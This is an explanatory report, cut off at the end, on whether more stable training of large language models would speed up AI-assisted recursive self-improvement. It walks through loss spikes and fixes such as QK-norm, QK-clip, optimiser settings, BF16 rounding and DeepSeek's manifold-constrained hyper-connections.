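# Does stable training of larger models speed up recursive self-improvement in AI?

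## What is the self-improvement loop, and where does training fit in?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. The companies that develop the largest AI models already use them to write code, run experiments and interpret results, and some of that work goes into the models' successors. Training a successor is one step in this cycle. It takes a great deal of computing time, and a large training run sometimes becomes unstable, so the company loses some or all of the computation it has paid for. Steadier training would save money, but it is harder to tell whether it would also make the cycle faster, because training is only one of several steps and "faster" can mean more than one thing.

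The statistician I. J. Good described the idea of a self-improvement loop as early as 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better ones. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, he wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

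### From an idea to a new model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers inside the function. The largest models have a trillion or more. The model's architecture determines how the function combines the parameters, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good.

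The loop is one full cycle from a research idea to a new model used in research. It starts when someone proposes a change, such as a new architecture, a different mix of training text or a better rule for adjusting parameters. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind all current frontier models, come years apart. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes the work in between: "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again".

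Testing every idea at full size would take too much compute, so researchers first train small models with and without a proposed change and extrapolate from the difference. This can mislead them because the benefit of a change can depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 arithmetic operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. A change that causes no problems in a small model can also make training unstable in a large one.

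The ideas that survive go into the main pretraining run. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. He thinks most other techniques merely harness the intelligence that this process produces. At each of the run's many steps, the model predicts a batch of text, and the software calculates how wrong the predictions were and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made them less wrong.

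The loss is the size of the error. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss on this token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 2.3 for 0.1. The average loss over all tokens in a text is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the company's test text, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a later model about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These scores correspond to a typical probability on the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean) of 37%, 40% and 47%. Scores are comparable only if the models are tested on the same text and split it into tokens in the same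 way.

During the run, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters and anything else it needs to resume from that point. Training is stable when the loss falls without large jumps, divergence or hidden numerical errors. A large jump in the loss is called a loss spike. The loss recovers by itself after some spikes, but others force a rollback, in which engineers resume from a checkpoint earlier than the latest one and discard all the training steps after that point.

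Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that Anthropic's models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. He also notes that researchers can use the pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 kept improving over many thousands of reinforcement learning steps, after a pretraining effort built from repeated small improvements to architecture and data.

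Pretraining therefore accounts for only part of the progress, and its share varies. OpenAI's loss figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), an analysis on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that capability at a fixed pretraining loss rises 52% as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of closed laboratories, which Ivanov is unsure about, eliminating pretraining instability would not directly affect roughly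 half of the progress.

In the last stage of the loop, the company uses the new model to help develop the next one. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research department was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each human working day, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026). Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than humans had worked. The agents wrote code, ran experiments, analysed results and did monitoring. These figures measure running time, not how much an agent gets done in an hour.

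In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 staff on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without any AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The factor by which AI speeds up researchers' work is called labour uplift. AI progress does not speed up by the same factor, because researchers also wait for computations to finish and for colleagues to check things. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

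### Assistants and successors

Good imagined a machine that surpassed every human before the process began, whereas the present loop started with much weaker systems, and people still direct it. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says it has not reached that point. OpenAI uses the term more freely and sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. deeplearning.ai's *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI's statement, along with observers who stress that coding agents under human direction are far from recursive self-improvement. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, called the subject a "hype train", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

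Much of this disagreement disappears when we distinguish AI that assists human researchers from AI that runs the whole loop unaided. An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 shows where the boundary lay at the time. The research problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of AI agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, with computing that cost about $18,000. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-size models.

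The other missing piece is judgement about what to try next. Anthropic examined 129 cases where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and its best model proposed a better next step 64% of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher had made a good move, the models proposed a better one only about 20% of the time. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

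How much unstable training slows the loop may depend on whether people steer it. While they do, their time and attention limit the pace, and some of the computation wasted by a failed run may not have been scarce. If AI systems ran the loop alone, Anthropic expects that the pace would depend entirely on the supply of computation and on how quickly the systems found ways to use it better. All the computation wasted by failed runs would then slow the loop.

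### Counting progress

Researchers compare a better training method with a larger supply of chips by converting both into the same unit. A compute multiplier is the factor by which an improved method cuts the computation needed for a given result. Effective compute is the actual training computation multiplied by all the multipliers accumulated since a reference date.

Davidson gives an example, again with invented figures. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25 operations and newer methods. Its researchers calculate, from how the 2025 methods improve with scale, that the old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to do as well. The multiplier is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3. In 2025 terms, the new model's effective compute is 10^26, ten times that of the old model. Of that tenfold increase, a factor of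 3 comes from more computation and about 3.3 from better methods.

A multiplier depends on what it is measured against. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the company Magic, reports a multiplier of more than 10 against the leading open-weight base models, but says Magic matched one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about 50 times fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that, across the field, the training computation needed for a fixed level of capability falls about sixfold each year.

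Their estimate uses the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmark results into one capability score. A single benchmark can't separate models that all score 0% or all score 100%. Ho and colleagues therefore assign each model a number for capability and each benchmark two numbers, one for difficulty and one for how quickly scores rise as capability increases, then fit all of them together. The first version covered about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores about 154 on the ECI, with a confidence range of 151.5 to 158.4 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

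The method has the same faults as its benchmarks, which developers can train for. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the deeper objection that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does. Ten points gained at one end of the index may not be the same amount of improvement as ten points at the other, which weakens any claim that progress is speeding up or slowing down.

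### What "speed up" can mean

Suppose a capability score has been rising by 10 points a year, and then something about training improves. Three different things could follow.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| One-off gain | 100 | 115 | 125 | 135 | 145 |
| Higher constant rate | 100 | 115 | 130 | 145 | 160 |
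| Rate that keeps rising | 100 | 115 | 135 | 160 | 190 |

A one-off gain moves progress forward once without changing the later rate, so the laboratory stays five points, or half a year, ahead permanently. With a higher constant rate, the lead grows by five points every year. If the rate keeps rising, as Good's argument implies, the yearly gains are 15, 20, 25 and 30 points. All three cases reach 115 after one year, so they look the same in early data.

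Acceleration is the ratio of the present rate to an earlier one. In all three cases it is 1.5 in the first year. It then returns to 1 for the one-off gain, stays at 1.5 for the higher constant rate, and climbs to 3 by the fourth year for the rising rate. Published estimates often cannot distinguish a higher constant rate from a rising one. For example, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. That estimate comes from fitting one straight line to the data before the break and another to the data after it. Because a straight line has a constant slope, the fit cannot show whether the rate has kept rising since the break.

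The ordinary trend already consists of one-off gains, since each efficient method helps once and then becomes part of the standard recipe. A laboratory that fixes one kind of training instability per model generation, as it always has, will keep improving at the same rate, because that rate already includes such fixes. To raise the rate, fixes would have to come more often, bring larger gains, or help produce other improvements.

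### How stability could matter

Stable training could reach the rest of the loop by four routes.

- Less wasted computation. A rollback discards steps that the company has paid for. In Davidson's example, losing a tenth of the 2026 run would cut its effective compute from 10^26 to 9 × 10^25.
- Shorter cycles. A run that needs no restarts finishes sooner, and the new model starts to help with research sooner. This saves calendar time only if the run was what everyone was waiting for.
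- Larger feasible models. If instability grows with size, it may cap the size of model that a company dares to train, however many chips it owns.
- Designs that would otherwise fail. Some efficient architectures and training settings may be usable only once something keeps them stable, and if their benefit grows with scale, as Davidson supposes for mixture of experts, the failures would fall where the benefit is greatest.

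The first route is limited because a company cannot save more computation than it was wasting. The fourth has no obvious limit and is the hardest to measure, because nobody publishes a list of the designs they abandoned.

The question can be framed as an experiment with two laboratories that have the same chips, researchers and AI assistants, but only one has methods that keep its large training runs stable. The experiment would follow both through several full cycles, recording how many months each cycle takes and the effective compute and ECI score of each new model. If the stable laboratory pulls ahead once and the two then advance at the same rate, stability brought a one-off gain. If its lead widens by the same amount each year, stability gave it a higher but constant rate of progress. If the lead widens by more each year, the gain is compounding. To credit the self-improvement loop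 with that compounding, one would also have to show that the better models were speeding up the research that followed.

No one has run this comparison, and outsiders see little of the evidence that could substitute for it. The evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

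## Why do large training runs become unstable, and how do the fixes work?

Most of the instabilities that engineers have traced start as a small effect that compounds. A signal passes through dozens of layers, and a long run takes hundreds of thousands of steps, so a change of a few per cent at each layer or step can become enormous before it shows in the loss. Larger models tend to have more layers and longer runs, which is one reason they fail in ways that small ones don't.

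### Depth and residual connections

Each layer of a language model takes in a list of numbers for every token and passes on a changed list. Suppose every layer made those numbers 10% larger. After 60 layers they would be 1.1^60, or about 300, times their original size. If every layer made them 10% smaller, only 0.9^60, or about 0.2%, would remain. During training, the software also computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It works from the last layer back to the first, so the same multiplication happens in reverse, and the early layers would receive gradients that are hundreds of times too large or almost zero.

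Residual connections remove most of this problem. A layer with a residual connection doesn't replace its input x but adds something to it:

new x = x + F(x)

Here F is the layer's own computation. After many layers, the result is the original signal plus everything the layers added. If each of 60 layers adds a tenth of the original size, the total is at most 7 times the original, compared with 300 times when the layers multiply the signal. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) credits the unmultiplied copy of the signal, which it calls the identity mapping, with keeping large-scale training stable.

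The sum stays this small only if F(x) does not grow with x. Transformers therefore normalise the input to F. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides a list of numbers by their root-mean-square, so the result always has the same overall magnitude. Most models then multiply each number by its own learnable gain.

### Attention scores that grow too large

Residual connections protect the path between layers, but values computed inside a layer can still grow out of control. The best-known case is attention, the part of a Transformer that combines information from different tokens. Each attention head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token, and a list called a key for each token it can draw on. The score (or logit) for a pair of tokens is the dot product of the query and key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each list. A function called softmax then turns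 the scores into weights that add up to 1.

Attention scores of 2 and 1 give softmax weights of 73% and 27%. If the scores grow tenfold, to 20 and 10, the weights become 99.995% and 0.005%. Attention is then saturated, and the slope of the softmax has fallen by a factor of about 4,000, so training barely corrects the head's errors. Because the head's query and key parameters are so large, a small change in the input can also shift almost all of its attention from one token to another.

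Scores grow easily because they are products of queries and keys. If training makes the queries and the keys 10% larger each, the scores rise by 21%. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that the highest score usually climbs steadily, often almost in a straight line, until attention is too peaked and the gradients spike. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced the failure in small models by raising the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. As the models grew, training diverged at lower learning rates.

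QK-norm normalises every query and key before the model multiplies them. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) defines a version that divides each one by the root-mean-square of its entries, separately for every head and token. A query or key with 128 entries then always has a length of √128, so the dot product of the two cannot exceed 128. The score is the dot product divided by √128, so it cannot exceed about 11.3, however large the parameters become. If a model adds learnable gains, the limit changes with them. In the 2023 experiments, normalising queries and keys let a model with 1.2 billion parameters train at a learning rate of 0.3, over a thousand times the peak rate DeepSeek later used for its largest model.

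More recent tests support this. In *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential*, Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026) trained models of about a billion parameters without the usual signal that marks each token's position. In two set-ups, the loss spiked after tens of billions of tokens and never recovered. They repeated one set-up with other random seeds, which changed the starting parameters and the order of the data, and the loss spiked again. The spikes came sooner with a higher learning rate. QK-norm eliminated them in both set-ups, but the models still ended with a higher loss than models with position information.

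The Chinese company Moonshot AI solved the problem differently for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. It used Muon, an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) that makes each update about equally strong in every direction. Models trained with Muon learn more from each token than those trained with older optimisers, but their attention scores grow faster. In a mid-sized test without protection, the scores soon passed 1,000, according to *论文专题讲解* (2025), a set of Chinese notes on the K2 report. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) explains that capping the scores afterwards was not enough because the underlying dot products still grew too large.

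Moonshot's method, QK-clip, therefore shrinks the parameters that produce the queries and keys. Kimi's own description gives the rule. After every step, the software compares the highest score with a threshold t and computes

η = min(t / highest score, 1)

It then scales the queries by η^α and the keys by η^(1−α), which multiplies every score by η. The value of α sets how the reduction is split between queries and keys. With the threshold at 100, as in K2, a highest score of 400 gives η = 0.25, and with α at one half, the queries and keys are each halved. K2's training applied the rule to each head separately, so heads below the threshold were unchanged. About 12.7% of heads needed clipping at least once in the first 70,000 steps. After that, no head reached the threshold, so clipping stopped on its own.

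*Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the full run covered 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Nobody ran the same model without clipping, so the run alone cannot show that clipping prevented spikes, although the mid-sized test makes it likely. The method also spread quickly, and by March 2026 *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) listed it as a supported feature of a widely used training library.

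Other work found problems with clipping. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) found it unstable at high learning rates, and that either QK-norm or careful control of the learning rates for the query and key parameters was enough to limit the scores. In preliminary experiments for *Motif 3* (2026), several heads shared one set of key parameters, and repeated clipping shrank these towards zero faster than training could rebuild them. The team changed the rule to split the reduction unequally between the queries and the shared keys.

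### Optimiser statistics that lag behind

Adam, the most common optimiser for language models before Muon, can destabilise training even when the model's own computation is sound. It keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. The size of a step is the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. Adam therefore changes parameters with tiny gradients by about as much as those with large gradients.

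Adam's steps can become too large because the second average usually adjusts more slowly than the first. Under Adam's original default settings, each step keeps 90% of the old gradient average but 99.9% of the old average of squares. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been small for a long time, then jumps to a much larger value and stays there. After 12 steps, the first average has reached 72% of the new value, while the square root of the second has reached only 11%. Adam's steps for that parameter are then about 6.6 times their normal size, which can cause the same problem in other parameters.

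Keeping 95% of the old average of squares instead of 99.9% nearly removes the overshoot, but makes the average noisier. In the same example, the largest step is only about 1.1 times the normal size. DeepSeek used 95% for the parts of its V4 models that it trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Many teams also clip the gradient, scaling the whole list down when its length passes a limit, so that one bad batch cannot distort the averages much. Muon avoids the overshoot because it sets the strength of each update afresh and keeps no average of squares that could fall behind.

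### The output layer and rounding errors

Adam also causes a much slower failure in the model's last layer. This layer has one row of parameters for each token in the vocabulary, which it uses to score that token as the possible next one. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. These depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves them unchanged.

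For this layer, the gradients of all the rows add up to zero, so a plain gradient step would leave the average row unchanged. Adam divides each gradient entry by a running average of its size, which differs between common and rare tokens. Adam's steps therefore don't add up to zero, and the average score drifts further and further from where it started.

The drift would do no harm if arithmetic were exact. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, October 2026) argues that it becomes harmful because computers round. Most large runs use BF16, a 16-bit number format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Between 1 and 2 it can represent steps of 1/128, but between 128 and 256 it can represent only whole numbers. Suppose two tokens have scores of 0.3 and 0.6. If drift adds 200 to both, BF16 rounds 200.3 to 200 and 200.6 to 201. The difference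 grows from 0.3 to 1, so the second token looks 2.7 times as likely as the first instead of 1.35 times.

To test this, Chen and colleagues trained models of 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount that makes the best use of computation for that size. They changed only the precision of the output layer. Runs that used BF16 throughout the layer failed first. Runs that kept a 32-bit master copy of the parameters but calculated in BF16, the standard practice, failed later. Runs that used 32 bits throughout the layer stayed stable with all five random seeds, even though their scores grew too. This is the best evidence in the paper, because it shows that scores can grow without making training unstable.

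They call these failures "time-bomb spikes". Two of their larger models, each with 404 million parameters, had nearly identical loss curves for most of training. Then the one with the higher learning rate stopped improving, and its loss rose until the end. A company whose training run failed this late would already have used most of its computing budget.

Using 32 bits for the output layer is the most direct cure and the most expensive, because this is one of the largest multiplications in the model. There are three cheaper ones:

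- z-loss adds a penalty to the training loss, equal to a small constant times (log Z)², where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The penalty grows as the scores drift away from zero.
- Centring subtracts the average row from every row after each step.
- Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent plus momentum, in this layer only, stops the drift at its source because that method doesn't rescale each entry separately.

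All three fixes kept the rounding error small and prevented the late failures in the 28-million-parameter tests. At the highest learning rates in the 404-million-parameter tests, only switching the optimiser remained competitive with carefully tuned versions of the alternatives.

The October experiments also covered fast spikes, from which the loss recovers. Chen and colleagues trained five pairs of models with matching seeds and settings, but only one model in each pair had learnable gains in RMSNorm. These gains greatly reduced the spikes. Changing the data helped much less. When they skipped the batches that set off a spike and restored the optimiser's earlier state, another spike soon followed. Hiding the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes but made the model learn worse. The weakness therefore lay mostly in the parameters or the optimiser, and particular batches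 only triggered the spikes.

These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the experimenters raised the learning rates to provoke failures. They acknowledge that natural spikes in much larger models may behave differently.

### Hyper-connections and DeepSeek's constraint

The fixes so far protect designs that were already in use. DeepSeek's work on hyper-connections instead made a new, unstable design usable at scale.

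An ordinary residual connection carries one stream of numbers through the network. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, carry several, usually four, and let the model learn how to mix them. The update becomes

new X = H·X + b·F(a·X)

X is now a table with one row per stream. The four weights in the vector a combine the streams into a single input for the layer F, and the four weights in b distribute F's output among the streams again. The 4 × 4 matrix H mixes the streams with each other. F requires no extra computation, so the model gains a wider channel between layers with little extra arithmetic.

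Most of the benefit comes from the mixing matrix H. When Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek switched on the three parts one after another, mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and all three parts together lowered it by 0.027. But H can also make training unstable. In an ordinary residual network, the original signal reaches the end unmultiplied, whereas here every layer multiplies it by another H. If each row of every H adds up to 1.1, then after 60 layers each row of the product adds up to about 300, which brings back the problem that residual connections had solved.

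DeepSeek's solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), forces H to be doubly stochastic, meaning that it has no negative entries and each row and column adds up to 1. Because of the row condition, each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing can't produce a number larger than the largest input. The column condition bounds the gradient in the same way during the backward pass. The product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, because an average of averages is still an average, so both bounds hold for any number of layers.

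To obtain such a matrix, the software takes the exponential of each raw entry, which makes every entry positive. It then applies the Sinkhorn-Knopp procedure, which repeatedly divides each column by its sum and then each row by its sum. *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) states the underlying theorem that suitable scaling of the rows and columns can make any square matrix of positive numbers doubly stochastic. Here is a 2 × 2 example.

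| | First row | Second row | Row sums | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 2 | 5, 2 |
| Divide columns | 0.800, 0.500 | 0.200, 0.500 | 1.300, 0.700 | 1, 1 |
| Divide rows | 0.615, 0.385 | 0.286, 0.714 | 1, 1 | 0.901, 1.099 |
| Divide columns | 0.683, 0.350 | 0.317, 0.650 | 1.033, 0.967 | 1, 1 |
| Divide rows | 0.661, 0.339 | 0.328, 0.672 | 1, 1 | 0.989, 1.011 |
| Limit | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.667 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

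Each full round cuts the remaining error in the column sums to about a ninth. DeepSeek runs 20 rounds and stops.

### The 27-billion-parameter test

Xie and colleagues trained three versions of a mixture-of-experts model with 27 billion parameters, using ordinary residual connections, unconstrained hyper-connections and mHC. At around step 12,000, the unconstrained version's loss surged and its gradients became erratic. To see why, they multiplied the H matrices of successive layers together and measured the product's largest row or column sum, ignoring signs. This "gain" should be close to 1. It peaked at about 3,000 without the constraint and at about 1.6 with it. The mHC version trained as steadily as the ordinary one and finished with a loss 0.021 lower, so its typical probability on the correct token was about 2% higher in relative terms.

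The benchmark differences look larger:

| Benchmark | Ordinary | Unconstrained | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
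| TriviaQA (facts) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| Average | 53.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 |

The unconstrained model recovered from its surge and still beat the ordinary one by 3.6 points on average. The constraint added another 0.9, so at this size most of the improvement came from the extra streams, and stability directly contributed a smaller part. Stability would be more valuable in a far more expensive run, where the model might not recover from a surge. Xie and colleagues also compared models of 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters and found that the advantage over ordinary connections shrank slightly as computation increased. By contrast, Davidson supposes that the benefit of mixture-of-experts grows with scale.

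The extra streams add little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic, because the chips must read and write four streams instead of one. After DeepSeek rewrote the low-level code, mHC added 6.7% to training time. The paper does not name the baseline for that figure. If it is the unconstrained version, as Yang and Gao (2026) assume in *mHC-lite*, mHC adds more than 6.7% compared with an ordinary network.

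### Objections to mHC

Yang and Gao's main criticism is that 20 rounds are often too few. *Phase transition of the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm* (2025) proves that the procedure converges quickly on most matrices but very slowly on some. The slow cases tend to have entries of very different sizes, which exponentials easily produce. In about 28% of the matrices Yang and Gao measured, the largest entry was at least 10^13 times the smallest. Each round ends by normalizing the rows, so the errors remain in the column sums, which govern the gradient. These sums were off by up to 100% in single layers and up to 220% in the product of all 24 layers. DeepSeek had averaged its matrices over many tokens before measuring them, which can hide such errors.

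A column sum of 3.2 is well above 1 but far below 3,000, and the mHC models in these tests trained normally. They had at most 360 million parameters, so it is still unclear whether the errors would build up to a dangerous level in a much deeper network. The same tests support DeepSeek's basic point. With 12 layers, unconstrained hyper-connections reached a loss of 3.264 on held-out web text, compared with 3.336 for ordinary connections. With 24 layers, that advantage disappeared (3.248 against 3.242), while mHC reached 3.198.

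Yang and Gao's alternative avoids the rounds. Every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams. Four streams have 24 possible orders, so the model can learn 24 weights that add up to 1, and the resulting matrix is exactly doubly stochastic. This method matched mHC's loss or came close to it in every test. But seven streams have 5,040 orders. Liu, Zhang and Li (2026) tried the method with seven streams in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, and the extra parameters outnumbered the model's own by about three to one and did not fit in memory.

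Liu and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that mHC is stable largely because it has stopped mixing the streams. In trained 28-layer models, they found that the H matrices had hardly moved from the identity matrix, which leaves every stream unchanged. The largest entry in a row was typically between 0.9 and 1. They suspect the constraint causes this, because averaging streams makes them more alike, so a model can keep its streams distinct only by not mixing them. Their own version allows negative entries and instead limits how much the matrix can stretch any input. On models of 0.75 to 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 1.0 to 1.7 points above ordinary connections on average, while mHC gained between 0 and 0.5.

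That is far less than the 4.5 points DeepSeek reported for mHC. Liu and colleagues used smaller models without mixture-of-experts layers and a different set of benchmarks, and nobody has established which of these differences explains the gap.

More mixing is not always better either. *cmHC* (2026), from a group that includes China Telecom and Huawei, calculates what happens over many layers when every H is forced a little way towards complete mixing. With a setting of 0.97, each layer reduces the limit on how much the streams' mixtures can differ to 0.96 times its previous value. After 60 layers the limit is 0.96^60, or about 9%, of its original value, and the streams are nearly copies of each other. The paper's remedy is to force some mixing in the early layers only. *cmHC* reports lower training loss with this design in models of up to 300 billion parameters, which are much closer in size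 to current frontier models than the ones the other critics tested.

### How DeepSeek stabilised V4

DeepSeek used mHC in both of its V4 models, with four streams and 20 rounds, as in the original paper. It trained the larger model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and 61 layers, on 33 trillion tokens. This showed that mHC works in a full-size run, which none of the smaller tests could show. V4's scores do not show how much mHC contributed, because DeepSeek also adopted a new kind of attention, the Muon optimiser and better data.

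It did not make the run stable by itself. The *DeepSeek-V4* technical report (2026) describes "notable instability challenges" and several further measures. One familiar measure was to normalise queries and keys. The new attention design let DeepSeek do this directly, so it did not need QK-clip.

The loss still spiked. Rollbacks restarted training, but the spikes came back. Chen and colleagues later found much the same when they skipped batches in small models. DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. In the larger model, each of these layers has a router that sends every token to 6 of 384 small networks, called experts. The routing seemed to make the extreme values worse, and the extreme values in turn disrupted the routing.

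DeepSeek broke this cycle with a method it calls anticipatory routing. At each step the model computes with its current parameters but chooses experts using a slightly older copy, so a sudden change in the parameters cannot change the routing in the same step. To avoid loading two copies of the model, the software works out the choices some steps in advance and stores them. Anticipatory routing makes training about 20% slower, so DeepSeek turns it on only after detecting a spike. The system then rolls back a short way, trains with anticipatory routing for a while and returns to normal. DeepSeek reports almost no overhead overall.

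The second measure limits the extreme values directly. Inside each expert, the model multiplies two numbers, so two large values produce a very large one. DeepSeek confined one number to the range from −10 to 10 and capped the other at 10. DeepSeek says that neither measure harmed the model, and that the company does not fully understand why they work.

### Failures that leave the loss curve smooth

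A spike is visible in the loss curve, but some errors damage a model while the loss keeps falling smoothly. One kind can even make the loss look better than it should.

A language model has to predict each token from the earlier ones alone. Mixture-of-experts routing can break this rule. If every token chooses its own experts, some experts get too many tokens and others sit idle. Engineers can even out the load by letting each expert pick the tokens that suit it best, up to a fixed number. But then the fifth token may lose its place because the ninth suits that expert better, which leaks information about a later token that the model can learn to exploit. That information isn't available when someone uses the finished model, because the later tokens don't exist yet. The same leak occurs if a crowded expert drops the tokens that suit it least.

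This account comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, which summarise a conversation with someone he does not name. Patel repeats a rumour that expert choice explains why Meta's Llama 4 disappointed, and says that token dropping was "apparently" an issue with Google's Gemini 2 Pro. Both claims are second-hand and lack supporting evidence. Patel doesn't see why such a small leak would do so much damage.

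Rounding can also cause errors without any warning. Random errors do limited harm because some are too high and others too low, but biased errors all push the same way and accumulate. For example, a running sum of ones stops growing at 2,048 in FP16, a half-precision format that keeps 11 significant binary digits. FP16 represents every whole number up to 2,048 exactly, but only even numbers from there to 4,096. The exact result of 2,048 + 1 lies halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2,048. Every later addition gives the same result, so after 10,000 additions the sum is about a fifth of the correct value.

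According to Patel's notes, a bug of this kind slowed the original training of GPT-4, when the software added up gradients from many chips in FP16. This is also hearsay, and Patel says the sum stops growing at 1,024, where FP16 can still count in ones. But FP16 sums can stall in this way at larger values. The usual fix is to keep the running sum in 32-bit floating point, which can count in ones to almost 17 million.

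A silent error can also become visible. Chen and colleagues cite work from September 2026 that found a rounding fault in the BF16 code many laboratories use for attention. Certain gradients that should sum to exactly zero do not, and the run becomes unstable late in training. According to Patel's notes, reinforcement learning has a related weakness. One program generates the model's attempts and another trains it, and if the two round differently, the training program gets slightly wrong information about what the model did.

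Patel asked whether training runs fail in only a few ways, so that a laboratory could eventually fix them all. The person he spoke to instead expected new failures to keep appearing at each larger scale.

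## How much does instability cost, and what does stability make possible?

Companies that train the largest models rarely publish how often their runs go wrong. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, contains one of the fullest public records. The team trained six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters and released their training logs. It also counted the loss spikes in discarded stretches of training, which never appear in a finished model's loss curve.

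### Spikes and rollbacks in six models

The loss falls during training, and some runs are noisier than others, so a fixed threshold would count spikes unevenly. The team's detector compares each step with the recent past:

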